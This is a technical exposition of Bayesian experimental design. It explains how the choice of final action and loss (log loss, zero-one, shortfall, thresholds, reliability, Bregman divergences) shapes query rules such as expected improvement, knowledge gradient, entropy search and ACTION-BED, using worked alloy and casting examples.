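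A tester may therefore use EI to choose queries and then recommend the design with the highest posterior mean, even if nobody has tested it. Once the queries are over, this is reasonable if the model is sound, since a wider choice can't lower the expected value of the best option. Any loss comes from the earlier queries, because EI values them for a different final decision. With one query left in the three-design example, EI leads the tester to test B instead of C, which loses 0.144. If the tester already expects to accept an untested design, KG is the better one-step rule. Where KG takes too much computation, Garnett suggests the version by Scott and colleagues that leaves out the value of permission, which would also have led the tester to C.

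## Other final actions and the queries they call for

KG and EI both assume that the tester ends by choosing one design and receives its value, but many experiments end differently. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) review laboratories in which learned systems select and run the experiments. They distinguish between improving a property, mapping a response and deciding between hypotheses, and argue that these tasks need different selection rules because they end in different decisions. The score α(x) gives a rule for each task once we specify its action set and loss.

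### Reporting a probability distribution

Suppose the final action is a report r that gives each design a probability of being the best. The action set contains every probability distribution over the designs. If θ is the design that is in fact best, the loss is −log r(θ). It depends on f only through θ, so, as with any log loss, the Bayes action is to report p(θ | D) itself, and the Shannon entropy of θ remains as the expected loss. The same holds after the query, with the result y added to the data. Writing S for Shannon entropy, we get

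α(x) = S[ θ | D ] − E_y[ S[ θ | D, y ] ],

which is the score that entropy search uses. Neiswanger and colleagues prove this for any feature θ of the function. If θ is the highest value instead of its location, the rule is max-value entropy search.

This score is the mutual information between θ and y, which is symmetric, so we can exchange the two:

α(x) = S[ y | D ] − E_θ[ S[ y | D, θ ] ].

Hernández-Lobato, Hoffman and Ghahramani, in *Predictive Entropy Search for Efficient Global Optimization of Black-box Functions*, use this second form because it is easier to approximate. It also shows that a query scores well when knowing the best design would make its result much easier to predict.

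Such queries can be nearly useless to someone who must then produce an alloy. Suppose recipe 20 is known to have a strength of exactly 520 megapascals. The belief about recipe 21's strength has mean 520 and standard deviation 0.5, and the belief about recipe 22's strength has mean 470 and standard deviation 50. These beliefs are independent, and one exact test remains.

| Next casting | Fall in entropy of the best recipe | KG |
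|---|---|---|
| Recipe 21 | 0.84 bits | 0.2 megapascals |
| Recipe 22 | 0.63 bits | 4.2 megapascals |

With entropy search, the manufacturer casts recipe 21 to learn which of two nearly equal alloys is stronger. Casting recipe 22 is worth about twenty times as much to the manufacturer, because that recipe has a 16 per cent chance of being the strongest, possibly by a wide margin.

### Is a report a real decision?

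In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) argues for treating a report as a decision. He observes that scientists usually have no clear idea of the utility of their results, so they cannot follow the textbook advice to maximise it. But they can report what they believe, and he shows that a reasonable constraint on the utility of a report leads to Shannon's measure of information.

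An online essay with the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, gives conditions under which the utility u must have the form A log r(θ) + B(θ). The utility must be smooth and strictly proper, so that only an honest report maximises its expectation. It must also be *local*, which means that it depends on the report only through the probability the report gave to the true value.

The argument for finitely many values of θ is short. The forecaster chooses probabilities rᵢ that add up to one and maximise Σ pᵢ uᵢ(rᵢ). At the maximum, pᵢ uᵢ′(rᵢ) is the same for every i. Honest reporting must be optimal, so rᵢ = pᵢ there, and pᵢ uᵢ′(pᵢ) is the same for every i. If there are at least three possible values, we can vary p₂ while holding p₁ fixed by adjusting p₃. The first product then stays fixed, and the second equals it, so p₂ u₂′(p₂) is constant as p₂ varies. The same holds for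 every i, so uᵢ′(p) = A/p, and uᵢ is A log p plus a constant that may depend on i. That constant, B(θ), has the same expectation before and after the query, so it drops out of the score.

Locality is harder to justify than honesty, as the essay concedes. Log loss gives the same score to a report that puts 90 per cent on a close neighbour of the best alloy and one that puts 90 per cent on a useless alloy, if both give the best alloy the same probability. But the difference would matter a lot to a reader who intends to use the report.

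Hennig and Schuler (2012), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, start from a more general decision. The tester names a design a, and the loss L(a, θ) depends on which design θ is best. The Bayes action minimises Σ p(θ | D) L(a, θ). (Their printed formula takes the minimum inside the average, which would let the tester learn θ before naming a design.) L(a, θ) can be a penalty for distance from the best design, though such penalties can lead to poor choices. If the peak is equally likely to be at 0 or at 10, squared distance leads the tester to name 5, where there may be no peak. L(a, θ) does not cover the shortfall in value, which depends on how good the named and best designs are and not just on where they lie.

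Hennig and Schuler adopt log loss after finding it difficult to make their approximations work well for many other losses, but they judge the searches by a different final action. In their main experiment, each search made 100 slightly noisy evaluations of 40 functions of two variables, drawn from the same model that the searches used. After every evaluation, the model-based searches chose the design with the best posterior mean. By the end, the shortfall under entropy search was just over a tenth of the shortfall under EI, the next best. On 30 functions from a more general model than the one the searches assumed, entropy search was barely ahead.

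So entropy search can work well for a final action it was not derived from. One reason may be that it assigns value to early queries that help only after later ones, as it did for the inspector's first scan. Hennig and Schuler suggest another reason, which is that noise made the value EI tries to beat too high. They did not test KG, the one-step rule for the final choice they scored, so their experiment does not show whether choosing queries by log loss works better than choosing them by the real loss.

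The algorithm of Hernández-Lobato and colleagues also uses log loss to choose queries, then returns the design with the highest posterior mean. *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (Garrido-Merchán, 2025) reports that entropy-based rules tend to outperform EI on a wide range of problems. Log loss is a sensible final loss for someone who will publish the distribution and leave its use to others. A manufacturer would be using it as a substitute for their actual loss, and how well that works has to be tested by experiment.

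### Passing a threshold with the design just tested

Suppose a bridge builder will accept any alloy stronger than a threshold τ, and the manufacturer must submit the alloy it has just cast. The loss is −1 if f(a) exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The action set has only one member, so the Bayes action involves no choice. The expected loss after an exact query at x is minus the chance that x passes, which gives the *probability of improvement*:

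PI(x) = P( f(x) > τ ) = Φ( (μ(x) − τ) / σ(x) ).

For the three designs, the best query depends on τ.

| Threshold | Chance that B passes | Chance that C passes | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.38 | B |
| 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | C |

B is more likely to pass when τ is below about 1.56 because its mean is higher, and C is more likely to pass when τ is above that because its spread is wider.

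In the derivation by Neiswanger and colleagues, the action set contains only the last tested design before the query and only x afterwards, whereas under EI the set grows. The full score is therefore PI(x) − 1 if the last tested design passes, and PI(x) if it doesn't. The subtracted term is the same for every x, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it can make the score negative. If τ is 0.9 and the tester has just tested A, submitting A is certain to succeed. Testing B first would force the tester to submit B, which passes with probability 0.91, so the query is worth −0.09. The proof that free information never has negative value doesn't apply here, because it requires the old Bayes action to remain available and the query removes it.

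The scores are the same if the tester may submit any tested design, so that the action set grows with each test, and none has passed so far. They change if the tester may also submit untested designs. With τ = 1.0, the tester could submit B at once and pass with probability 0.84. Testing either B or C first raises this probability to 0.90, because the tester then succeeds if at least one of the two is above 1.0. The two tests are therefore equally valuable, although the probabilities of improvement for B and C are 0.84 and 0.38, respectively.

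People often search for a maximum using PI with τ set to the incumbent's value. This can lead to queries very close to the incumbent, because the loss ignores the size of an improvement. In the smooth example, suppose the prior mean is 0 and one exact test has returned 1.5. At a small distance d from that test, the posterior mean is about 1.5 − 0.75d² and the standard deviation is about d, so the chance of beating 1.5 is about Φ(−0.75d). This chance rises toward one half as d goes to zero, even though any improvement so close to the first test would be tiny. With τ raised to 2.0, PI is highest at a distance of 0.76, where the chance of beating τ is 0.09.

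In Hennig and Schuler's main experiment, PI gave the worst final recommendation of the model-based searches they singled out as global, but it had the lowest cumulative regret. Both results fit its tendency to choose designs close to ones already known to be good.

### Naming the best design or losing the shortfall

In *ranking and selection*, someone compares a finite number of systems, usually by simulation, and must pick the one with the highest mean. *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (2022) defines the two usual criteria. The probability of correct selection is the chance that the chosen system is the best. The expected opportunity cost is the expected simple regret of the chosen system.

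Zero-one loss and the shortfall loss, max f − f(a), both allow any design as the final action, but their Bayes actions can differ. Under zero-one loss, the Bayes action is the design most likely to be best. Under the shortfall loss, it is the design with the highest posterior mean, and the query rule is the knowledge gradient. For example, if one design is worth exactly 1.0 and two others each have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 1, the first has the highest mean but only a 29 per cent chance of being the best, while each of the others has a 35 per cent chance.

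The queries differ as well. For recipes 20 to 22, casting recipe 21 is better than casting recipe 22 under zero-one loss, because it raises the chance of naming the best recipe by 0.42 rather than 0.16. Entropy search also ranked recipe 21 above recipe 22, for the same reason: neither loss measures how little would be lost by choosing the wrong one of recipes 20 and 21.

Chick and Inoue (1998), in *Sequential Allocations That Reduce Risk for Multiple Comparisons*, work out how many extra simulation runs each system should get under both losses. The exact optimum has no convenient formula, so they minimise a bound built from comparisons between the current leader and each rival. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between a rival and the leader, and let c be the gap between their means divided by s. When runs are cheap and beliefs are normal with known noise, the rival's number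 of runs, apart from a deduction for what is already known, is proportional to

√( φ(c) / s ) under the shortfall loss,

√( c φ(c) / s² ) under zero-one loss.

Among rivals with the same c, zero-one loss shifts effort towards those with a small s, where the possible differences in value are small. When a rival is exactly level with the leader, c is zero and the second formula gives that rival no runs. This is a defect of the bound, because a run can help most to identify the best system when two systems are tied.

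They tested the zero-one version on five inventory policies from a simulation textbook, to find the one with the lowest monthly cost. Each policy had 10 initial runs, and 100 more were available. They compared it with an older procedure by Yosef Rinott, which guards against the worst case and uses the variances but not the means.

| Policy | Mean cost after 10 runs | Standard deviation | Extra runs, Rinott | Extra runs, Chick and Inoue |
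|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123.9 | 4.1 | 48 | 42 |
| 2 | 122.7 | 2.0 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 124.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 28 |
| 4 | 132.4 | 2.8 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 145.2 | 3.0 | 21 | 0 |

Rinott's procedure allocates 37 runs to policies 4 and 5, which are very unlikely to be the cheapest, and only 3 to the current leader. Chick and Inoue conservatively estimated the evidence for a correct selection, starting at 0.63. On average, the estimate rose to 0.969 with Rinott's allocation and to 0.9993 with theirs, which reached 0.974 with only 50 extra runs. The estimate somewhat favours their allocation because both come from the same Bayesian model, but the table clearly shows that Rinott's allocation wastes runs.

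Their longer paper, *New Two-Stage and Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* (2001), again lets the user choose either loss. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) uses the 2001 paper's shortfall version with a fixed budget to represent such two-stage methods. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) drops any requirement on the probability of correct selection and counts only the cost of sampling plus the opportunity cost. This approach seems right for most business choices, where picking an almost equally good system does almost no harm. Zero-one loss suits problems where a near miss is worthless, such as finding which of several components caused a failure.

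### Several designs, level sets and target values

Some final actions consist of many parts. Neiswanger and colleagues propose losses for four of them.

| Final action | Loss | Bayes action |
|---|---|---|
| k guesses, of which only the best counts | −max( f(a₁), …, f(aₖ) ) | good designs that are unlikely to fail together |
| k good designs that differ from each other | −Σ f(aᵢ) − Σ d(aᵢ, aⱼ) | designs with high means, far apart |
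| Say which designs exceed each threshold cᵢ | −Σᵢ Σ_z aᵢ(z) ( f(z) − cᵢ ) | aᵢ(z) = 1 where μ(z) > cᵢ, otherwise 0 |
| Find designs with prescribed values tᵢ | Σ ( f(aᵢ) − tᵢ )² | means close to the targets, with little uncertainty |

The first case arises when a laboratory can synthesise a final batch of materials and needs only one of them to succeed. If the tester can choose two of the three designs, they should choose B and C, because the better of the two has an expected value of 1.48. A has a higher mean than C, but the better of A and B has an expected value of only 1.33. A second guess is useful when the first one fails, so the spread of its value and its correlation with the first both matter. The resulting queries resemble KG's, except that a small part of the budget goes to learning about the other guesses.

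In the second case every chosen design counts, and d is a distance that rewards variety. The distance term doesn't depend on f, so only the posterior means and the distances affect the choice. The chosen set also depends on how much strength a unit of distance is worth, which someone has to decide.

The third case is *level set estimation*, for example mapping where the prevalence of a disease exceeds 1 or 2 per cent. Here aᵢ(z) is a number between 0 and 1 that states whether z is above threshold cᵢ. A wrong answer costs more the further f(z) is from the threshold. We can choose each aᵢ(z) separately, so the value of a query is a sum of one-design problems. With b(z) as the slope of the mean at z and G as before,

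α(x) = Σᵢ Σ_z |b(z)| · G( |μ(z) − cᵢ| / |b(z)| ).

G falls quickly, so a design adds much to a query's score only if the query could move the design's mean across a threshold. High-scoring queries are therefore informative about designs near a threshold, and a design known to be far above every threshold adds almost nothing.

For the last case, the expected loss is Σ [ ( μ(aᵢ) − tᵢ )² + σ²(aᵢ) ], so a design's variance adds to the loss. If the target is 1.2, A has an expected squared error of 0.04 and B has 0.10, although B's mean is closer to the target. One use is building a library of nanoparticles of specified sizes.

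Neiswanger and colleagues tested their method on the last three losses against random queries, KG, and *uncertainty sampling*, which queries wherever the prediction is least certain. For level sets, they also compared it with a rule that queries where it is most uncertain which side of a threshold a design lies on.

The experiments on diverse sets aimed to find five designs. On a two-variable version of Alpine, a standard test function with many peaks, their method concentrated its queries on five separate peaks. KG put most of its queries on the highest peak, and the other two methods spread theirs over the whole range. Their method also had a lower final loss on versions of Alpine with three and five variables and on a model of vaccination rates across the United States.

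The level-set experiments used a function made of several hills and a satellite map of night-time light in Pennsylvania. Unlike the other methods, the proposed method placed its queries along the boundaries, including both boundaries at once when there were two thresholds. The third task was to find five places with vaccination rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent. The queries followed a route from the highly vaccinated East to a region in the North with low rates, and the method again outperformed the others.

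These results are good evidence that the approximations work and that the queries are made where the losses imply they should be. They are weaker evidence of a general advantage, because only one method used the loss on which all of them were scored. KG, for instance, is designed for a different problem. Neiswanger and colleagues say they had to use general-purpose methods for comparison because nobody had developed specific rules for these tasks.

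### Choosing the most reliable design

Manufactured products never match their designs exactly. Suppose an alloy must withstand 450 megapascals. One recipe has a nominal strength of 530, but small errors in its composition shift the strength with a standard deviation of 40. Another has a nominal strength of 500 and a standard deviation of 10. The first fails about 2 per cent of the time and the second about three times in ten million, so the recipe with the lower nominal strength is more reliable.

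Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026), in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, study this problem for very rare failures. A memory chip contains millions of cells, for example, so each cell may fail with a probability of at most about one in a million to one in a hundred million. The action set contains the nominal designs. A product made to design a comes out as a + u, where u is a random error with a known distribution, and it fails if f(a + u) reaches a limit c or if a + u falls outside the permitted range. Ignoring that range, the failure probability is

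P(a) = Pᵤ( f(a + u) ≥ c ).

If P(a) is the loss, the Bayes action is the design with the lowest posterior mean of P(a). With exact observations, this mean is Eᵤ[ Φ( (μ(a + u) − c) / σ(a + u) ) ]. It reflects both production errors and uncertainty about f, so a design can look unreliable just because nobody has tested near it.

For rare failures, Buckingham and colleagues care more about the order of magnitude of the failure probability, which suggests the loss log P(a). This loss can favor a different design than P(a) does. Suppose one design is known to fail once in a million, while another is equally likely to fail once in a hundred thousand or once in a hundred million. The second has a higher expected failure probability, about five in a million, but a lower expected order of magnitude, 10^−6.5. To save computation, their rule uses the logarithm of the expected probability instead of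 the expected logarithm. Their method would therefore recommend the first design, and it only approximates the one-step rule for log P(a).

Unlike an ordinary search for the best value of f, this problem calls for queries about the boundary between working and failing products, but only the parts of it that production errors could plausibly reach from a good nominal design. In a two-variable example, their version of KG concentrated its tests on those parts, while an earlier algorithm by Huang and Chan spread them evenly around the whole boundary.

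Buckingham and colleagues ran each method 30 times on 12 problems with 2 to 16 variables. Their best version of KG came first or joint first on 10 of them. They deliberately included problems where it should have no advantage. In one, the boundary was a circle, so every part of it mattered equally, and Huang and Chan's algorithm did just as well. On another, with ten variables and over a thousand local minima, another older algorithm did slightly better than both.

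### The same two tests under six final actions

The next table uses designs A, B and C again, with one exact query left. Within each row, the action set is the same before and after the query.

| Final action | Bayes action now | Value of testing B | Value of testing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report each design's chance of being best (log loss, bits) | A 0.10, B 0.63, C 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Name the best design (zero-one loss) | B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
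| Choose one design (shortfall) | B | 0.025 | 0.169 |
| Choose two designs, the better one counts | B and C | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Choose two designs, both count | A and B | 0.003 | 0.267 |
| Choose a design worth 1.2 (squared error) | A | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. When the tester chooses two designs and only the better one counts, testing B and testing C are equally good. After either test, the tester can choose the design that is still uncertain and the better of the other two, which guarantees having the best of the three. When the target is 1.2, testing B is better. A test changes the choice only if the result is between 1.0 and 1.4, and so closer to the target than A is. The probability of this is 0.47 for B and 0.14 for C.

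In every row, a result that leaves the Bayes action unchanged adds nothing to the value of a test, however surprising it is. The rules therefore favor queries whose results could change the final action, with more weight on changes that reduce the loss more. When the final action is to report probabilities, any change in them changes the action, so entropy search can use a casting to compare two alloys that differ by half a megapascal.

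## Computing the query rule for an arbitrary loss

With three designs, a few integrals give the value of every test. For a recipe with six ingredients and an unusual loss, choosing the next query means solving

min over x of E_y[ min over a of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D, y ] ].

The term H(p) is the same for every query, so we can drop it when maximising α(x). For each query x and possible result y, the computer must average the loss over the possible functions f and find the action with the lowest average. It must then average that lowest loss over the possible results y, and search for the query x that makes this average smallest.

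Suppose a computer does this directly. For each of 100 candidate queries, it simulates 64 results, and for each result it compares 50 actions by averaging the loss of each over 100 simulated functions. Choosing a single casting then takes 32 million evaluations of the loss. The computer also needs 6,400 posteriors, one for each simulated result. A Gaussian process posterior can be computed from a formula, but many other models need a new simulation for each posterior, and at one second each these simulations would take nearly two hours.

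The upper-envelope method for KG removes the search over actions, but it works only for the loss −f(a) and a finite list of designs, so other losses need different shortcuts.

### One action for each imagined result

Balandat, Karrer and colleagues (2019), in *BoTorch*, proposed a "one-shot" way to compute KG over a continuous range of designs. The computer draws M standard normal numbers Z₁ to Z_M and keeps them fixed. For any query x, they give M imagined results,

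y_m = μ(x) + √( k(x, x) + s² ) · Z_m.

Each imagined result gets its own action a_m. With L(a, y) for the expected loss of action a after result y, the computer then minimises

(1/M) Σ_m L(a_m, y_m)

over the query and all M actions at once. Each action appears in only one term of the sum, so minimising the sum over all the actions is the same as minimising every term separately. The nested problem has become a single ordinary one. Because the draws stay fixed, the sum is also a smooth function of x and the actions, and a standard optimiser can follow its slope. At the end the tester makes the query x and discards the imagined actions.

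Neiswanger and colleagues extend the method to other losses. The loss must be differentiable and depend on f only at finitely many designs, which the action determines. If L has no formula, they estimate it by averaging over N further random draws, which they also hold fixed.

Small samples cause two kinds of error, one of which comes from imagining too few results. In the three-design example, an exact test of C changes the choice only if Z exceeds 0.6. With four imagined results, there is a 28 per cent chance that none of them exceeds 0.6, and the test then appears to be worth nothing. The score for a given query can be too high or too low, but optimising over queries favours those that happen to suit the draws, so the winning score tends to be too high.

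The other error comes from estimating L. The optimiser picks the action that does best on the N draws, and its average loss on those draws tends to be lower than its true expected loss. Suppose one design is worth exactly 1.0, and an untested one has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1. If the computer estimates the second design's mean from four draws, the better of the two will seem to be worth 1.20 on average. A query that reveals nothing about either design would therefore seem to be worth 0.20, half the true value of testing the second design. With 100 draws the error falls to 0.04. The bias is largest when much uncertainty remains after the query, so it favours uninformative queries. For the loss −f(a), the computer can avoid this bias by using the posterior mean.

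More draws reduce both errors, and Balandat and colleagues give convergence results for their use of fixed samples. But every imagined result adds another action to optimise. With six ingredients and 64 results, the computer has to adjust 6 + 64 × 6 = 390 numbers. If the final action is a set of five recipes, it has to adjust 1,926. The optimiser may also stop at a poor local solution, which makes the query look less valuable than it is, the opposite of the sampling bias.

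KG can be computed over a short list of well-chosen designs instead of the whole range. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) proposes a One-Shot Hybrid Knowledge Gradient and reports that it is fast and keeps its performance in higher dimensions even with few designs on the list.

In 2022, Neiswanger and colleagues timed their implementation on a test function of two variables. Choosing one query took an average of 6.9 seconds with their general rule, 6.6 with KG and 0.5 with EI. The absolute times are now dated, but the comparison is still useful because the general rule took only slightly longer than KG.

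Losses with jumps are harder to optimise because an optimiser cannot follow a slope that is zero almost everywhere. Buckingham and colleagues had this problem when searching for reliable designs, where a product either fails or does not. Uncertainty about f smooths the jump at the failure limit, since the probability of crossing that limit varies gradually. There is no such uncertainty at the edge of the permitted range, so they smoothed that jump artificially.

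Rare failures are also hard to sample. Estimating a failure probability of one in ten million to within about 10 per cent would require simulating around a billion products. Buckingham and colleagues instead used *importance sampling*. They simulated larger production errors than the factory would make, then weighted each error by its true probability density divided by the density they drew it from.

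### Losses whose best action is a mean

For some losses, a formula gives the best action and the computer does not have to search for it. Squared error is the familiar example, with the posterior mean as its Bayes action. Huang and colleagues use a much larger family. Take any smooth, strictly convex function φ. The *Bregman divergence* from a to t is the height of φ at t above its tangent line at a:

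D(t, a) = φ(t) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(t − a).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when a equals t. Suppose the loss is D(t, a), where t is the unknown quantity and a is the tester's estimate, and let m be the mean of t. Averaging over t gives

E[ D(t, a) ] = E[ φ(t) ] − φ(a) − φ′(a)(m − a) = ( E[ φ(t) ] − φ(m) ) + D(m, a).

Only the last term depends on a, and it is zero when a = m. The Bayes action is therefore the mean, and the generalised entropy is E[ φ(t) ] − φ(m). For squared error, φ(t) = t², so

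D(t, a) = t² − a² − 2a(t − a) = (t − a)²,

and the generalised entropy is E[ t² ] − m², the variance. The converse also holds under mild conditions: if the posterior mean is always the Bayes action, the loss is a Bregman divergence, apart from terms that the action cannot affect.

The theorem also allows a weight w(t) on the loss, for users who need more accuracy at some values than at others. The tester multiplies the posterior by w, rescales the result to a probability distribution, and uses the mean of that distribution as the estimate. The generalised entropy is the same expression as before, computed under the reweighted distribution and multiplied by the average of w under the original posterior.

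Consider a Gaussian process and a weight of exp(t), which makes errors more serious where the true value is high. The reweighted belief about f(c) is still normal, with the same variance and with its mean raised from μ(c) to μ(c) + σ²(c). If the tester must estimate f at many designs c, the value of a query at x works out as the average over c of

exp( μ(c) + σ²(c)/2 ) · k(c, x)² / ( k(x, x) + s² ).

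The first factor is the expected weight, and the second is the reduction in variance. A design with a predicted value of 3 gets about twenty times the weight of an equally uncertain design with a predicted value of 0.

Huang and colleagues tested this weight on a function of one variable. Each run began with three noisy observations and added 25 more. The table gives the average losses over 25 runs.

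| Rule for choosing queries | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Fall in variance | 0.34 | 107 |
| Weighted fall in variance | 1.59 | 72 |

Each rule did best on its own loss. A rule used with a different loss could do worse than random queries, as the weighted rule did on plain squared error.

This function is a severe test because nearly all the weighted loss comes from one or two of the 97 test points. It has a narrow peak about 17 units high, while its next peak reaches about 4.5, so the weight at the top of the highest peak is over 300,000 times the weight at the next. The model's prior was also badly wrong for this function, since it gave every value a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A weighted loss of 72 corresponds to an error of roughly 8 units at the peak, so the prediction there was poor even under the better rule. Huang and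 colleagues do not specify whether they scored plain or reweighted means. Plain means would not be the Bayes action for the weighted loss.

They found the same pattern in three real data sets, on the slump of concrete, the resistance of yacht hulls and the price of houses. The weight favoured accuracy at low values, and each rule again had the lower loss on its own criterion. In three classification problems, they weighted errors on two of the classes 50 times as heavily as errors on the others. The weighted rule queried more examples from those two classes and reduced the weighted loss.

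Huang and colleagues also compared queries chosen for squared error with queries chosen for the *Linex* loss, which is exp(α(b − t)) − α(b − t) − 1 when the prediction is b and the truth is t. With positive α, it penalises large overestimates much more than underestimates of the same size. They report that the queries chosen for Linex loss did better on that loss and worse on squared error, often by a factor of ten. But if beliefs are normal, the generalised entropy of the Linex loss is α²σ²/2, a fixed multiple of the variance. Their model was a Gaussian process, so exact versions of the two rules would have chosen identical queries. Only the final predictions should differ, with the Linex prediction lower by ασ²/2. The reported gap must therefore come from something else, perhaps the way they estimated the scores.

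The theorem removes the search over actions but leaves an average inside another average, which still needs simulation if the model has no formula for its posterior. The theorem also doesn't cover the manufacturer's choice of an alloy, because the best final action there is the design with the highest posterior mean, and that design is not itself a mean.

### Learning a rule for the final action

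Rossa and colleagues avoid both the inner search and the posterior. Let h be all the data from an experiment, and let L(a, h) be the expected loss of action a given h. An *action rule* π specifies an action π(h) for every possible h. No rule can do better on any h than the best action for that h, so

E_h[ min over a of L(a, h) ] ≤ E_h[ L(π(h), h) ].

The rule that always picks the Bayes action makes the two sides equal. Therefore

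E_h[ min over a of L(a, h) ] = min over π of E_h[ L(π(h), h) ].

The minimum is now outside the average, so it is taken over whole rules instead of single actions. The equation requires a Bayes action to exist for every h, and the rule must be regular enough for its average loss to be defined. If no action attains the minimum, rules that come arbitrarily close to it suffice.

With two scans, the casting inspector can get two "sound" readings, one of each, or two "flawed" readings, and can pass or reject the batch in each case, which makes eight rules. Under the rule "reject only after two flawed readings", the inspector passes a flawed batch with probability 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.102 and rejects a sound one with probability 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072. The expected loss is 0.174, the lowest of the eight and the same as before. This calculation doesn't use the probability of a flaw given the readings. Someone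 could also estimate the expected loss by simulating batches and scans, applying the rule and counting the mistakes.

In ACTION-BED, the method of Rossa and colleagues, one neural network chooses each query based on the data so far, and another turns the complete data into a final action. The computer simulates a large batch of whole experiments, each with a true state drawn from the prior, and adjusts both networks to reduce the average loss of the final actions. It then repeats this with new draws. If the simulated results vary smoothly with the queries, the method can pass the slope of the loss back through them to the query network. Otherwise it can use a cruder estimate of the slope, which requires more knowledge of the probabilities in the model.

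For fixed networks, this simulated average is an unbiased estimate of their expected loss. The main risk is that a poor action network cannot use the results of queries, which makes the queries look worthless. Rossa and colleagues therefore usually train the action network on random queries first. Skipping this step made the final results slightly worse.

Rossa and colleagues compared ACTION-BED with two established methods that train a query network to gain as much information as possible, measured by Shannon entropy. *Deep adaptive design* (DAD) trains the network by gradient descent, and ALINE uses reinforcement learning with a reward after every query. For both methods, the researchers then froze the query network and trained an action network for the final loss.

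In one task, two hidden sources emit signals that fade with distance, and the tester places a sensor 30 times before giving their locations. In two others, the tester applies 50 successive torques to a single or double pendulum and then estimates physical properties such as its masses and lengths. In the last task, the tester sees five small noisy patches of a handwritten digit and must identify it. Lower figures are better in every row.

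| Task and final loss | ACTION-BED | DAD | ALINE | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources, squared error (×10⁻²) | 0.55 | 5.6 | 0.21 | 22.4 |
| Sources, logarithmic variant | −10.10 | −6.58 | −8.11 | −3.16 |
| Single pendulum, squared error (×10⁻³) | 6.0 | 7.2 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Double pendulum, squared error (×10⁻⁴) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| Digits, wrong answers on test images | 2.6% | 18.2% | 8.4% | 28.6% |

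The logarithmic variant adds the logarithm of the squared error to the squared error, so reducing an already tiny error still lowers the loss noticeably. Networks trained on it located the sources more precisely in typical cases but made more large mistakes, and their mean squared error was five times that of networks trained on squared error.

ALINE was clearly better at locating the sources under squared error. Rossa and colleagues suggest that getting a reward after every query helps ALINE find them, whereas ACTION-BED learns only from the final loss. ALINE also needed about two and a half times as much computing. The next table gives total training time in minutes on one graphics processor, with squared error as the loss for the first three tasks.

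| Task | ACTION-BED | DAD | ALINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 1,171 | 1,214 | 2,962 |
| Single pendulum | 240 | 670 | 2,120 |
| Double pendulum | 501 | 934 | 3,013 |
| Digits | 9 | 53 | 357 |

Once trained, the networks choose queries and final actions almost instantly, but nearly twenty hours of training is a lot for an experiment that someone will run only once. At the 2022 speed of 6.9 seconds per query, one-shot optimisation could choose all twenty of the manufacturer's castings in under three minutes. Training makes more sense when a laboratory will repeat the experiment many times or must choose the next query immediately.

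### Matching the loss or training better

ACTION-BED differs from its rivals both in choosing queries for the final loss and in how well it trains its networks, so its lower losses do not isolate the benefit of matching queries to the loss. In the source task, the version of ACTION-BED trained on the logarithmic loss gathered more information about the sources than either rival, although the rivals had been trained to gather it. Its estimated lower bound was 17.1 natural units, against upper bounds of 17.0 for ALINE and 16.4 for DAD. At least part of ACTION-BED's advantage must therefore come from an objective that is easier to optimise.

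The digit task also helps distinguish the two explanations. Its final loss is the log loss on the digit, and by the equivalence between losses and scoring rules, minimising that loss is the same as maximising information about the digit. A variant of DAD called iDAD has the same aim, but it misclassified 4.9 per cent of the test images, while ACTION-BED misclassified 2.6 per cent. Matching therefore cannot explain the difference between them. It may explain much of the larger gap between iDAD and ordinary DAD, which aims to maximise information about the whole image and misclassified 18.2 per cent, although those two methods also train differently.

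Joint training may also give ACTION-BED an advantage, since the rivals' action networks were trained on queries that were already fixed. Rossa and colleagues tested this on the source task by freezing ACTION-BED's query network and training a new action network for it, and the results were only mildly worse. Swapping action networks between separately trained query networks worsened the results much more, because each action network had been trained on data from its own query network's queries.

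The single pendulum experiment gives the best evidence for matching the queries to the loss. Rossa and colleagues trained ACTION-BED once on plain squared error and once on a version that weights some of the unknown properties more heavily. For both losses, the ideal final action is the posterior mean of each property, so ideal action networks would be identical and only the queries should differ. DAD serves as a control because they retrained its action network but kept its queries the same.

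| Method | Loss used in training | Plain squared error (×10⁻³) | Weighted squared error (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTION-BED | plain | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| ACTION-BED | weighted | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| DAD | plain | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| DAD | weighted | 7.3 | 4.4 |

Retraining only DAD's action network reduced the weighted error by 0.6 and left the plain error almost unchanged. When ACTION-BED could also change its queries, the weighted error fell by 1.4 and the plain error rose by 3.8. The queries must have shifted towards the heavily weighted properties at the expense of the others. On the double pendulum, the same change of loss lowered ACTION-BED's weighted error by only 8 per cent and raised its plain error by 3 per cent, so similar torques seem to have worked for both losses.

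## Planning more than one query ahead

Except for the jointly trained networks of ACTION-BED, the rules so far value each query as if the final action came immediately after it. But a manufacturer with twenty castings still has nineteen left after the first. An early casting may be worth making only because of what it lets the manufacturer learn from later ones.

### Working backwards from the last query

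The exact solution starts at the end. Let W₀(D) be the expected loss of the Bayes action given the data D, and let Wₜ(D) be the lowest expected loss that the tester can achieve with t queries left. Then

W₀(D) = min over a of E[ ℓ(f, a) | D ],

W₁(D) = min over x of E_y[ W₀(D, y) ],

Wₜ(D) = min over x of E_y[ Wₜ₋₁(D, y) ].

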